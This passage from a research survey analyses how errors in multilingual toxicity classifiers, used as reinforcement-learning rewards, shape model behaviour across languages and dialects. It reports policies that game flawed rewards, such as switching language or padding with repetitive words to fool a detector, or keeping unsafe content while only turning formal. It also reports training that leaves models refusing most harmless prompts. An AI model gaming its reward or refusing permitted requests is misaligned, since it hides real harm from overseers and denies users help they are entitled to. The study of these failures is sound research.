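The best measurements for an unfamiliar script come from romanised Hindi (Hindi in Latin letters), the form of the Hindi insult that Perspective scored at 0.10. Sabadin and colleagues tested five systems on HateCheck and its multilingual version, whose Hindi sentences are all romanised. They measured how many harmless sentences that resemble hate speech each system flagged, such as those quoting a hateful remark to condemn it. They also measured how much implicit hate each system missed, meaning hateful statements without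 slurs, swearing or open insults. The table gives percentages for three of the five systems. For Qwen3Guard, only the label "unsafe" counts as a flag.

| System | Error | English | Arabic | Romanised Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa toxicity classifier | Harmless text flagged | 51.8 | 43.9 | 57.7 |
| | Implicit hate missed | 42.1 | 51.7 | 18.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | Harmless text flagged | 26.2 | 28.7 | 19.9 |
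| | Implicit hate missed | 8.6 | 63.4 | 77.1 |
| PolyGuard | Harmless text flagged | 60.7 | 69.0 | 56.7 |
| | Implicit hate missed | 0.7 | 15.9 | 40.0 |

Two systems can make opposite errors on the same language. In romanised Hindi, the toxicity classifier missed little implicit hate, but only because it flagged most sentences, including the harmless ones. Qwen3Guard-8B flagged few harmless sentences but missed more than three quarters of the hateful ones. Used as a yes/no reward, the toxicity classifier would penalise most of these harmless sentences, while Qwen3Guard-8B would give full reward to most of the hateful ones.

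No threshold would fix this, because the classifiers rank sentences little better than chance in Arabic and romanised Hindi. Qwen3Guard-8B's AUC, which measures ranking accuracy, was 0.84 in English, 0.59 in Arabic and 0.54 in romanised Hindi, where 0.5 is chance. PolyGuard's figures were 0.87, 0.59 and 0.54, although its training data includes both Arabic and Hindi. Native speakers could usually judge the sentences correctly, with individuals averaging 86% accuracy across the two kinds of sentence in Arabic and 92% in Hindi.

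A larger model didn't help much with romanised Hindi either. From the smallest Qwen3Guard to the largest, the average AUC in the nine other languages rose from 0.65 to 0.81, while the AUC in romanised Hindi stayed at 0.54. On RTP-LX, the gap between languages did shrink as Qwen3Guard got larger, but most RTP-LX prompts are toxic, so a guard model that flags text readily gets a high F1 there. Sabadin and colleagues used harmless sentences chosen to look like hate, which such a model would wrongly flag.

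Their test didn't include the Hindi sentences in Hindi's own script, so it can't separate the effect of the alphabet from that of the language. The guard models normally judge requests to a chatbot, but here they had to judge hate speech on social media. Two of the three authors work for a company that sells moderation software, though they tested only open systems made by others.

### Reclaimed slurs and in-group speech

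Some communities use reclaimed slurs, once aimed at them, to express solidarity or affection. HateCheck tests this use with pairs such as "We fought hard for queer rights", which is harmless, and "That's only natural for a queer like you", which is hateful. Röttger and others tested four English classifiers in 2021 and found accuracy between about 18% and 40% on the harmless reclaimed slurs, with the two commercial classifiers doing worst. The same classifiers handled harmless swearing almost perfectly, presumably because their training data had plenty of friendly swearing but very few reclaimed slurs.

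Newer systems still make this mistake. Sabadin and colleagues found that the smallest Qwen3Guard, released in 2025, flagged 52% of the harmless reclaimed slurs. They also describe a 2021 study of tweets by well-known American drag queens, which found that many of their accounts scored as more toxic than white nationalists' accounts. Drag queens often trade friendly mock insults to prepare each other for real hostility, and a classifier that scores one tweet at a time can't take that relationship into account.

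Speakers don't always agree with HateCheck's official labels. In the French version, annotators marked 55% of the sentences officially labelled harmless as hateful. The harmless sentences included quotations, negations and mentions of minority groups, but no reclaimed slurs, which should be even harder to label. The three guard models matched the official labels at least as well as the French annotators did, because the annotators' agreement with those labels was so low.

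Majority voting settles such disputes in favour of whichever group makes up most of the panel. Suppose a quarter of annotators belong to the community in question and all consider a reclaimed slur harmless, while all the others consider it toxic. A random panel of five would then label it harmless only about 10% of the time. Recruiting more annotators from the community would raise that figure, but members may still disagree among themselves.

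Reclaimed slurs are harder to score in reinforcement learning than in moderation, because their acceptability depends on who says them and a chatbot belongs to no community. Many people who accept such a word from a friend would object to it from a chatbot, so a low reward may be right when the policy uses the word in its own voice. The same reward would be wrong when the word appears in a history of the gay rights movement, a line of dialogue in a story, or a faithful translation. A classifier that receives only the answer often can't distinguish these cases. Even one that also receives the prompt needs training labels that distinguish them, and annotators who rate tweets written by people have never had to do that.

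## How classifier errors change what the model learns

Some classifier errors cancel out during training, while others grow. To see which, write the reward in language L as

r = a − b·t + noise,

where t is the answer's true toxicity from 0 to 1, a is an offset, and b is the sensitivity, meaning how far the reward falls as true toxicity rises from 0 to 1. Each language or dialect has its own a and b. With a perfect classifier and a reward of 1 − p, a and b are both 1 and there is no noise. If every German score is 0.085 too high, a is 0.915 in German. If the worst abuse in some language scores only 0.3 above harmless text, b is 0.3 there.

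The formula is simplified, and the figures derived from it are illustrations, not measurements on trained models. "Noise" here means errors with no pattern that the policy could learn. A classifier gives the same text the same score every time, so many of its errors have a pattern, and these errors have worse effects.

### Offsets within one language

If all the answers in a GRPO group are in the same language, subtracting the group mean gives

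r_i − mean(r) = −b · (t_i − mean(t)) + noise_i − mean(noise).

Subtracting the mean removes the offset a, because a is in every reward and therefore also in the mean. The offset doesn't affect the standard deviation. Lowering every German reward by 0.085, or even by 10, would leave GRPO's advantages unchanged.

PPO has no group mean, but an offset doesn't push its policy in any particular direction either. For each answer y, the algorithm changes the policy's parameters in proportion to the reward times ∇ log π(y | x), the direction that makes y more likely. Averaged over all possible answers, the contribution of a constant a is

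Σ π(y | x) · a · ∇ log π(y | x) = a · ∇ Σ π(y | x) = a · ∇ 1 = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The same argument covers any baseline that depends on the prompt but not on the answer.

Adding the same offset to every reward in one language makes the policy's updates more random. For example, consider a policy with two equally likely answers, rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, and no baseline. Each sampled answer changes the log-odds of the better answer by +0.30 or −0.20 (times the learning rate), which averages 0.05. If an offset adds 0.3 to both rewards, the changes are +0.45 or −0.35. The average is still 0.05, but estimating it requires more samples. PPO's value model takes the prompt as input, so it can learn that rewards in one language are higher and remove most of this extra variance.

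The offset does not always cancel. Quark sorts texts from many prompts together, so in a multilingual pool an offset in German scores would push German texts into the worse groups. With a yes/no reward, an offset can also push a harmless answer over the threshold.

### Offsets between dialects

A policy that answers in the language of the prompt rarely mixes German and Italian in one group of responses. It is more likely to mix dialects, because it may answer the same prompt sometimes in African American English (AAE) and sometimes in mainstream English. The difference between the classifier's offsets for the two dialects then stays in the advantages.

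The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves in response. Take the training objective, average reward minus β times the KL divergence. Setting its derivative for each answer's probability to zero, while keeping the sum of the probabilities at 1, gives the best policy:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(y) / β).

Suppose AAE answers get 0.1 less reward than equally harmless answers in mainstream English, and β is 0.05. The odds of an AAE answer are then multiplied by exp(−0.1/0.05), or 0.135. If half the original policy's answers were in AAE, the share would fall to 0.135/1.135, or about 12%. A share of 10% would fall to 1.5%. For comparison, the average score gap in the tweets Ghimire studied was 0.131, though some of that gap may not be error.

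The table shows the final AAE share for other values, always starting from 50%.

| Dialect penalty | β = 0.02 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8% | 27% | 38% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 12% | 27% |
| 0.3 | under 0.001% | 0.2% | 5% |

GRPO can push the share lower still, because it divides the rewards by their standard deviation but does not rescale the KL penalty. With a standard deviation of 0.1, a reward gap of 0.1 becomes an advantage gap of 1. The odds would eventually shrink by a factor of exp(20), or nearly 500 million. A real run would stop long before that, but the KL penalty would no longer hold the share near 12%. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on faulty rewards, describes variants such as Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation. Other developers leave out the KL penalty, which removes its limit on how far the share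 can fall.

A yes/no reward may preserve more African American English (AAE). Lee and colleagues proved that among policies that give only accepted answers, the one closest to the original policy in KL divergence keeps those answers in their original proportions. The first classifier that Sap and colleagues trained had false-positive rates of 46.3% for AAE and 9.0% for white-aligned English. If a policy's harmless answers were split evenly between AAE and white-aligned English, and the classifier made errors at the same rates, removing the flagged answers would lower the AAE share from 50% to 37%.

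That result assumes the policy can learn exactly which AAE sentences the classifier flags. If it could learn only each dialect's average reward, 0.54 for AAE and 0.91 for the other, the AAE share would fall below 0.1% at β = 0.05. A real policy probably ends up between these extremes, depending on how fine a pattern it can learn.

A dialect can also disappear from a model's output without any classifier error. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) analysed a simplified version of GRPO with yes/no rewards and no KL penalty. Among equally good kinds of answer, the one that was most common at the start eventually replaced the others. A fall in AAE after training therefore does not prove that the classifier penalised it.

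### Language switching

Offsets between languages matter if the policy sometimes answers in a different language from the prompt. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case, in which two models were trained on arithmetic with a close relative of GRPO and got no reward for answers that a language detector classified as English. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo3-7B filled its answers with repetitive English words, which the detector did not classify as English. Both models then improved at arithmetic, though later than with a correct reward.

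A policy can also switch languages when the reward doesn't depend on language. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO on school maths problems translated into Ukrainian, and rewarded only correct answers. The share of Ukrainian words in the model's output fell by 82.6 percentage points to 0.3%, while accuracy rose by 17.1 points to 70.9%. Some sampled answers drifted into English. These were correct more often, so they got positive advantages, which made English more likely in the next round. An extra reward for staying in Ukrainian almost completely prevented the switch, but modestly reduced accuracy.

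The switch did not happen in every case. The same model kept more than 94% of its words in the target language after training on Chinese or Japanese. Qwen-2.5-1.5B stayed in Korean when trained on the school problems, but its share of Korean words fell to 14.5% after the researchers added harder problems.

A toxicity reward could cause a similar drift if the classifier scored one language too high. Suppose a policy answers 2% of German prompts in English, and the classifier scores German text 0.085 too high. The best policy would then answer about 10% of German prompts in English at β = 0.05, and about 59% at β = 0.02. This drift can happen only if the policy already uses the other language occasionally, because training can only reinforce answers that the policy samples. For this reason, *GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues, 2026) rewarded reasoning in a given language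 only if at least 2.5% of the original model's reasoning already used it.

The maths experiments are evidence that GRPO can change a policy's language, but not that a toxicity offset would change it as much, because the reward for a correct answer in those experiments was far larger than 0.085.

### Low sensitivity

A sensitivity of 0.3 means that the policy gains less than a third as much reward for the same reduction in toxicity. With the offset and noise left out, the training objective is

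average(−b·t) − β · KL = b · [average(−t) − (β / b) · KL].

Multiplying the whole objective by b doesn't change which policy is best, so low sensitivity acts like a larger β. At b = 0.3, the KL penalty is in effect 3.3 times as strong. Suppose 20% of the original policy's answers are mildly rude, with a true toxicity 0.2 higher than the others. With β at 0.05, the best policy is rude 0.5% of the time if b is 1 and 7% of the time if b is 0.3, a gap that longer training would not close.

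Low sensitivity also makes toxicity count for less relative to helpfulness. Suppose the reward is the sum of a helpfulness score and the toxicity reward, and a blunt answer is 0.1 more helpful than a polite one but 0.2 more toxic. At b = 1, the blunt answer's total reward is 0.1 lower than the polite one's. At b = 0.3, it is 0.04 higher, so training with the same formula favors the polite answer in a language where b = 1 but the blunt answer in a language where b = 0.3.

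GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the problem harder to see. The advantages in every group have a standard deviation of 1, so a language with a weak signal gets updates as large as any other. But the division enlarges the noise along with the signal. If true toxicity within a group has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the noise has one of 0.1, the correlation between advantage and true harmlessness is

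0.2·b / √(0.04·b² + 0.01).

This is 0.89 at b = 1 and 0.51 at b = 0.3. True toxicity accounts for 80% of the variation in advantages at b = 1 but only 26% at b = 0.3, where learning the right direction equally reliably takes about three times as many answers. With the division, the KL penalty is effectively 1.7 times as strong at b = 0.3 as at b = 1, rather than 3.3 times.

Classifier noise matters more as training succeeds. Once the standard deviation of the answers' true toxicity falls to 0.02, the correlation between classifier scores and true toxicity is only 0.20 at b = 1 and 0.06 at b = 0.3. GRPO still scales the advantages to the same size, so most of each update comes from classifier error.

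### Yes/no rewards

The same formula works for a yes/no reward if t is 0 for a harmless answer and 1 for a toxic one. With FPR as the false-positive rate and FNR as the false-negative rate, the average reward is

(1 − FPR) − (1 − FPR − FNR) · t.

The sensitivity is therefore 1 − FPR − FNR, which statisticians call Youden's index, or J. It is 1 for a perfect classifier, 0 for one that performs at chance, and negative for one that does worse. J can differ greatly between languages. On the difficult sentences Sabadin and colleagues used, Qwen3Guard-8B's error rates give a J of 0.65 in English, 0.08 in Arabic and 0.03 in romanised Hindi.

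Rad and colleagues showed that the average advantage of good answers over bad ones in GRPO is J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. In their analysis, the policy improves if J is positive, drifts if it is zero and gets worse if it is negative. They confirmed this by adding random errors to the rewards of a model learning to write Python. A small positive J only slows learning if there is no KL penalty, but Gupta and Joshi point out that with a penalty, the policy settles at a level that depends on J.

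The two kinds of error may not be equally harmful. Gupta and Joshi report that a programming model scored 20.8 with correct rewards. At a J of 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were good answers that got no reward and 14.6 when most were bad answers that got one. A rewarded bad answer is called a "false positive" in research on maths and programming, but it corresponds to a toxicity classifier's false negative. If the same holds for toxicity, missed abuse would do somewhat more damage than false alarms at the same J.

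Tolerance to random errors also depends on the model. In another study they cite, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72% on a maths test after the researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. Noise can also harm skills that training doesn't target. According to the survey, a Llama model's accuracy on a separate reasoning test fell from 73.9% to 43.9% in one experiment in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025).

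#### Groups that teach nothing

With a yes/no reward, many GRPO groups are wasted because all their answers get the same verdict. If the classifier flags each answer with probability q, the share of wasted groups of eight is

(1 − q)^8 + q^8.

Suppose 10% of the policy's answers are toxic in each of two languages, and the classifier never flags a harmless one. In the first language it detects 90% of toxic answers, so q is 0.09 and 47% of groups are wasted. In the second it detects 20%, so q is 0.02 and 85% of groups are wasted. The same number of prompts therefore produces less than a third as many useful groups in the second language. If only 1% of answers are toxic, 7% of groups are useful in the first language and 1.6% in the second.

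Some developers remove the wasted groups, as the Qwen Team did before training. If a developer starts with equal numbers of prompts in the two languages, 78% of the remaining groups come from the language with the better classifier, so the training data contains less text in the language where the classifier misses more abuse.

False alarms also create reward differences within a group, so having few wasted groups isn't necessarily a good sign. In the earlier example, the classifier caught 90% of toxic comments in language A and 60% in language B, and it flagged 2% and 8% of harmless ones. If 10% of answers are toxic, 40% of groups are wasted in language A and 32% in language B, but most flags in language B are wrong. When one answer in a group of eight is flagged, it gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38 each, so a single false alarm can penalise a harmless answer heavily.

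### Abuse that the classifier misses

Low classifier sensitivity slows learning, but if the classifier rates a toxic response as less toxic than a harmless one, the model learns to prefer the toxic one. With Perspective's scores and a reward of 1 − p, the Hindi insult gets 0.90 and the harmless "You are a Tamilian!" gets only 0.26. If both appeared in the same group, training would favour the insult, and a smaller β or a longer run would make the result worse.

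Training can increase undetected abuse even when the classifier gives it the same reward as polite answers. Suppose 20% of a policy's responses to hostile prompts are polite, 60% are abuse that the classifier detects, and 20% are abuse that it misses. With equal rewards for polite answers and missed abuse, training removes the detected abuse and leaves the other two in equal proportions. Total abuse falls from 80% to 50%, but missed abuse rises from 20% to 50%, and the same classifier now detects no toxicity.

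#### Over-optimisation of a proxy reward

A toxicity classifier's score, when used as a reward, is a measurable proxy for what the developer wants. At first, raising the score usually improves the true quality of the answers too. If training continues, the policy increasingly produces answers that the classifier overrates, and true quality falls while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking when the policy exploits a specific flaw.

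*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes experiments in which a "gold" reward model provided the true reward and other reward models served as proxies. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the true reward followed

R = d · (c₁ − c₂ · log d),

where c₁ and c₂ depend on the proxy's size and training data. The reward rises to a peak at d = exp(c₁/c₂ − 1) and then falls.

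A hypothetical example shows why the same stopping point may not suit two languages. Suppose c₂ is 0.5 in both, but c₁ is 1 in the language with a good classifier and 0.75 in the one with a worse classifier.

| KL divergence | True reward, good classifier | True reward, worse classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 1.24 | 0.82 (peak) |
| 7.4 | 1.36 (peak) | 0.68 |
| 20 | 1.12 | 0.00 |

A developer who stopped training at the first language's peak would already have passed the second language's peak. At a KL divergence of 20, the policy would still be much better than the original in the first language but no better in the second.

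A KL penalty doesn't necessarily solve this. In the 2022 experiments, it raised the proxy reward a policy could reach at a given KL divergence, but didn't measurably improve the true reward there. It can still keep the policy from moving too far. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) finds that the limit on how far it can move depends on how many human comparisons the proxy is based on. By analogy, languages with less labelled data may need a stricter limit. The true reward can also rise and then fall without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods that train directly on human preferences.

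These results are for preference reward models. The constants could be quite different for a toxicity classifier, but the cause is the same. Training favors outputs that get high rewards, and some high rewards are errors.

#### Which errors a policy exploits

Egashira and colleagues tested which errors a policy exploits by building checkers that rewarded any answer containing a certain word, even if its arithmetic was wrong. Accuracy levelled off below the normal result when the word was "Certainly", and fell almost to zero when it was "python". In the "python" case, the policy learned to write code-like text and invent the output, rather than simply insert the word into normal answers, because answers containing "python" usually looked like that.

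To explain the difference, they measured whether answers with a trigger were better or worse than average when scored correctly:

C = average true advantage of the answers that contain the trigger.

Common triggers led to collapse when C was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative C tended to fade. The overall error rate predicted the damage poorly. A checker that accepted answers slightly too high or slightly too low did less damage than one that accepted errors on only one side, even though the one-sided checker made fewer mistakes at the start.

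Formal language could be such a trigger for a guard model. In the *BabelSafe* tests, Qwen3Guard-8B missed nearly all unsafe queries written in professional or bureaucratic language. If the same weakness applies to answers, a policy could keep its unsafe content and change only the style. Formal answers are not usually worse than others, so a plateau seems more likely than a collapse, with the policy becoming more formal but no safer.

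How easily a policy can exploit a classifier may also depend on the classifier's type. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which language models that write out a verdict were fooled by simple patterns in up to 77.9% of cases, whereas models that output only a score were robust. Guard models resemble the first type, and toxicity classifiers such as Detoxify resemble the second. But the models in the experiment checked maths answers, so the result may not apply to toxicity classifiers, and a policy could easily exploit Detoxify's dependence on single words such as "stupid".

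A classifier's error rates can also change during training because the text the policy writes changes. One checker in the survey rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. Testing a classifier on comments collected before training may therefore miss the errors that matter most by the end of training.

### Errors that spread between languages

A policy uses the same network for every language, so an update from German answers also changes parameters it uses for French. Dobler and colleagues measured how training in one language affects performance in others. They used GRPO to train nine models on reasoning problems in one of 11 languages at a time, then tested each in the others. On average, training in English raised scores by 25.9 points in English, 22.9 in German and 17.3 in Swahili. Training in Swahili raised the Swahili score by 32.2 points. In some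 cases, training in one language severely reduced performance in others on tasks outside the training set.

Those models learned from correct rewards, but the effects of incorrect rewards could spread across languages in the same way. In the earlier example, the sentence ending "as a gay man" had an advantage of −1.73 in German, −1.69 in English and +1.00 in French. Suppose the policy's tendency to write the sentence in each language is the sum of a part specific to that language and a part shared by all three. Training raises the French part by 1.00, but the three advantages add up to −2.42 and lower the shared part. If the shared part responds more than about 0.41 times as strongly as the language-specific part, the sentence becomes less likely in French, even though the French classifier scored it correctly.

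What the policy learns in one language can also help in another. If a classifier is no better than chance in romanised Hindi, its random errors there should roughly average out, and the policy may still become less toxic in Hindi because of what it learns in English. But it would learn little about Hindi insults that have no English equivalent.

### Effects by error and reward design

The table combines the derivations with the experimental evidence. "Graded" means 1 − p or a guard-model probability.

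| Error | Reward design | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Offset, all answers in one language | Graded | None in GRPO; extra variance with a poor baseline |
| Offset, all answers in one language | Yes/no or hybrid | More false alarms or more missed abuse near the threshold |
| Offset, answers in several dialects or languages | Graded | Moves towards the variety with lower toxicity scores |
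| Low sensitivity | Graded, with a KL penalty | Stays more toxic; helpfulness outweighs toxicity more easily |
| Low sensitivity | Graded, in GRPO | Updates of normal size that contain more noise |
| Missed abuse | Yes/no | More groups that teach nothing; undetected abuse survives |
| False alarms in one dialect | Yes/no or hybrid | Uses the dialect less, or avoids the wording that the classifier flags |
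| Toxic text ranked above harmless text | Any | Learns to write the toxic text, more so with longer training |
| Any learnable error in one language | Any, with shared parameters | Can change behaviour in other languages |

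## What detoxified models show

Most experiments on detoxified models did not use reinforcement learning. Researchers instead removed toxic text from the training data, tuned models on pairs of good and bad answers, or steered a model's output during generation. These methods also depend on toxicity classifiers or their labels, so the experiments can show whether labelling errors affect the finished model. They are only indirect evidence about classifiers used as rewards, because in reinforcement learning the policy keeps generating new text for the classifier to score and so has many more chances to produce text that the classifier scores wrongly.

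The experiments that used Perspective as a reward, Quark and the sentence-level one by Wu and others, covered only English and reported toxicity averaged over prompts. Reinforce-Detoxify also used reinforcement learning in English, with a classifier adjusted to reduce bias against identity groups.

### Lost quality in African American English

The clearest evidence that classifier errors reach a model comes from two English studies from 2021, neither of which used reinforcement learning. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tried four ways of detoxifying GPT-2 medium:

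- fine-tuning on non-toxic comments;
- PPLM, a form of guided decoding in which a small toxicity classifier adjusts the model's internal state as it writes;
- GeDi, another form of guided decoding, which combines the model's word probabilities with those of a second, smaller model;
- output filtering, which keeps the least toxic of ten continuations.

All four relied on Civil Comments, Jigsaw's set of English comments with toxicity labels.

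Xu and colleagues measured perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to a choice between 20 equally likely tokens. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets containing minority identity terms such as "gay" or "Muslim".

The result for African American English (AAE) is larger but harder to interpret. Before detoxification, perplexity was about three times as high on AAE tweets as on white-aligned tweets with the same meaning. As Xu and colleagues made GeDi stronger, the ratio rose to almost 400. GeDi's default strength made perplexity nearly infinite, so the highest ratios may come from a model that was close to breaking down. Xu and colleagues also used Perspective to identify harmless tweets, so the test may have left out harmless AAE tweets that Perspective scores as toxic.

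Crowdworkers then compared the detoxified models' continuations with GPT-2's, for 50 prompts in each dialect. The detoxified models did worse on AAE prompts in topic, fluency and style. The workers preferred GeDi for staying on topic half as often on AAE prompts as on white-aligned ones.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind filtered the training data instead in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). They used Perspective to score the documents in C4, a large collection of English web text, and trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on what was left after filtering. The strictest filter removed every document that scored above 0.05, leaving 22% of the documents. The resulting model predicted ordinary text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size.

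Filtering widened existing gaps between groups in the model's loss (the logarithm of perplexity) and created new ones. Loss rose more on AAE tweets than on white-aligned ones. The unfiltered model had almost the same loss on text about male and female actors (3.412 and 3.414), but the filtered models did worse on text about women. Among ethnic groups, text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase afterward.

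Welbl and colleagues also had annotators rate their detoxified models' output and found differences of at most 4% in grammar and 1% in comprehensibility. The annotators rated continuations of general web prompts, where a loss of quality in AAE would hardly show, so these results don't necessarily conflict with the crowdworkers' ratings.

#### Why a small change in loss can mislead

Loss can also hide the disappearance of a topic or dialect. Welbl and colleagues proved that if an output filter accepts any given text with a probability of at least ε, the loss per token on a text of n tokens can rise by at most

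−ln(ε) / n.

Suppose a filter blocks nine out of ten texts about female actors, so that ε is 0.1. The loss on a 100-token text then rises by at most 0.023 per token, which is easy to overlook.

The same holds for reinforcement learning. In the earlier example, a reward penalty of 0.1 for AAE reduced AAE's share of answers from 50% to 12% at β = 0.05. For a 100-token AAE answer, this drop adds only 0.014 to the loss per token. A researcher would have to count how many of the policy's answers are in AAE to detect the change.

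#### Perspective and human judges disagree

Welbl and colleagues prompted the original model and the most strictly filtered one with the beginnings of tweets in both dialects. Perspective's figures below are the share of prompts for which it rated at least one of 25 continuations toxic. The human figures are average ratings from 0 to 1.

| Model | Judge | AAE prompts | White-aligned prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
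| Original | Perspective | 72% | 59% |
| Filtered | Perspective | 22% | 14% |
| Original | Annotators | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Filtered | Annotators | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Perspective rated the model's output as more toxic after AAE prompts, both before and after filtering. The annotators saw no clear difference between the dialects, but with 100 texts per group and standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04, they could have missed a modest real gap. The measures also differ, since Perspective's uses the most toxic of 25 texts and the annotators' averages single texts. Still, we would expect Perspective to show this gap if the model continued AAE prompts in AAE and Perspective scored the dialect as more toxic than it is.

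After filtering, a high score was also less reliable evidence of toxicity. Annotators judged most of the detoxified models' continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be false positives. The models no longer produced most of the truly toxic text, so a larger share of what Perspective still flagged was harmless. Of the most strictly filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". A policy rewarded for low toxicity scores could increase its reward further by avoiding the word.

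There is little newer evidence on this kind of loss. In their 2026 survey, Dan and colleagues warn that detoxification can suppress identity-related language, but the three experiments they cite for this in their discussion all date from 2021. They also cite a 2025 paper's argument that filtering harmful content can deepen the underrepresentation of vulnerable groups. The 2021 models were small and had no instruction tuning, so the size of their losses is a poor guide to losses in current chatbots.

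### English preference tuning in 17 languages

Detoxification in one language can help in others. The team behind *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts without reinforcement learning. If y₊ is the preferred text and y₋ the other one, DPO minimises

−log σ(β · [log (π(y₊ | x) / π_ref(y₊ | x)) − log (π(y₋ | x) / π_ref(y₋ | x))]),

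where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). This makes the preferred text more likely relative to the other one, measured against the original model. The pairs are fixed before training, so no classifier scores the model's new text.

The team used 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic English continuations. They gave the models RTP-LX prompts in 17 languages and recorded how often at least one of 25 short continuations was toxic. They also measured the perplexity of the continuations with a separate multilingual model; higher perplexity means less fluent text. The table shows averages over all the languages.

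| Model | Toxic before | Toxic after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 46.8% | 3.9% | 18.7 | 23.7 |
| BLOOM, 1.7 billion | 45.6% | 6.3% | 18.6 | 25.4 |
| BLOOM, 7.1 billion | 49.2% | 14.5% | 19.1 | 21.6 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 55.5% | 21.4% | 14.3 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 64.2% | 20.1% | 16.3 | 19.9 |
| Aya-23, 8 billion | 56.8% | 23.2% | 15.8 | 18.3 |

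The fall was 92% for mGPT but only 59% for Aya-23. The team attributes the difference mainly to the training method used for the four larger models, which changed less than 2% of their parameters. Every model became somewhat less fluent, and Llama 2, Llama 3 and Aya-23 also produced less varied text.

#### Toxic neurons that languages share

The proposed explanation is that mGPT uses the same neurons for toxic content in many languages. Each of these neurons responds to a pattern in the text and, when active, makes certain words more likely. The team trained a simple classifier on mGPT's internal state, using Jigsaw's English comments as examples, and used it to select 100 candidates from 196,608 neurons. Of those candidates, 36 were active when the model continued toxic English prompts. Some of these 36 promoted sexual or political words in several languages at once.

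When the team turned these 36 neurons down, average toxicity across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032. Because the team changed the neurons directly, this is better evidence than a correlation that they contribute to toxicity. DPO also made the neurons less active in every language, although its training pairs were all English.

Transfer was weakest in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, the languages for which mGPT had the least pretraining text. The better mGPT could match sentences in a language with their English translations, the more toxicity fell in that language. The correlation was 0.73, so this measure accounts for about half of the variation between languages.

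If reinforcement learning acts on the same neurons, an English reward could lower toxicity in Hindi too. Errors could spread the same way, so a reward that wrongly penalises an identity word in English might make the model avoid its equivalents in other languages.

#### Perspective as the judge in every language

Perspective scored the toxicity of every continuation, and the team chose the 17 languages because Perspective supports them. Its errors don't necessarily distort the percentage drop in toxicity. If it detects half of Hindi abuse both before and after training, the measured rate will be half the true rate each time, and the percentage drop will be correct.

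Perspective scores will overstate the fall in abuse if training removes mostly the kinds that Perspective detects. That is plausible here, because the training pairs were English and Perspective missed at least some insults without English equivalents. Suppose 40% of Hindi continuations are abusive and Perspective detects half of these. If training removes 90% of the abuse it detects and 20% of the rest, the measured rate will fall by 90%, from 20% to 2%, while the true rate falls by 55%, from 40% to 18%. The team acknowledges that they did not analyse how much culture-specific toxicity fell.

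### Singlish and other recent experiments

In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) trained SEA-Lion, a Llama 3 model adapted to Southeast Asian languages, directly on a local variety, Singlish. They built prompts from Singlish posts on a forum and on Reddit, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write refusals as the preferred answers to unsafe prompts.

The researchers compared three methods, none of them reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to copy good answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs pairs of answers, which they had only for unsafe prompts. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) learns from single answers labelled good or bad, so it could also use the safe prompts. A Singlish classifier called LionGuard classified answers as toxic or not, and a general refusal detector counted refusals. All figures are percentages.

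| Training | Toxic answers to unsafe prompts | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SEA-Lion) | 50.5 | 9.3 | 0.2 |
| SFT | 9.8 | 98.5 | 1.2 |
| KTO | 5.5 | 76.5 | 3.4 |
| DPO | 7.4 | 92.7 | 69.4 |
| SFT, then KTO | 8.7 | 99.6 | 1.0 |
| SFT, then KTO on unsafe prompts only | 8.4 | 99.3 | 30.6 |

The abstract reports a 99% reduction in Singlish toxicity, and Lemofouet and colleagues repeat this figure in their review. The table shows toxicity falling from 50.5% to 8.7%, an 83% reduction. The 99% seems to come from the refusal rate.

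DPO made the model refuse more than two thirds of safe prompts. The choice of training prompts explains much of this, because KTO also caused many more needless refusals when Lim and colleagues left out safe prompts. In the Qwen3Guard experiment, a policy trained by reinforcement learning on harmful prompts alone learned to refuse nearly everything.

The figures also raise doubts about how the answers were scored. After SFT and KTO, the model refused 99.6% of unsafe prompts, yet LionGuard classified 8.7% of its answers as toxic. These shares total 108.3%, so at least 8.3% of the prompts got an answer that counted as both a refusal and toxic. Either LionGuard flagged refusals or the refusal detector mistook toxic answers for refusals. If LionGuard was wrong, perhaps because some refusals repeated the offensive words, using it as a reward would penalise refusals that the developers wanted.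 Ratings by Singlish speakers could establish whether those answers were refusals, toxic or both.

#### Repetition that passes as safe

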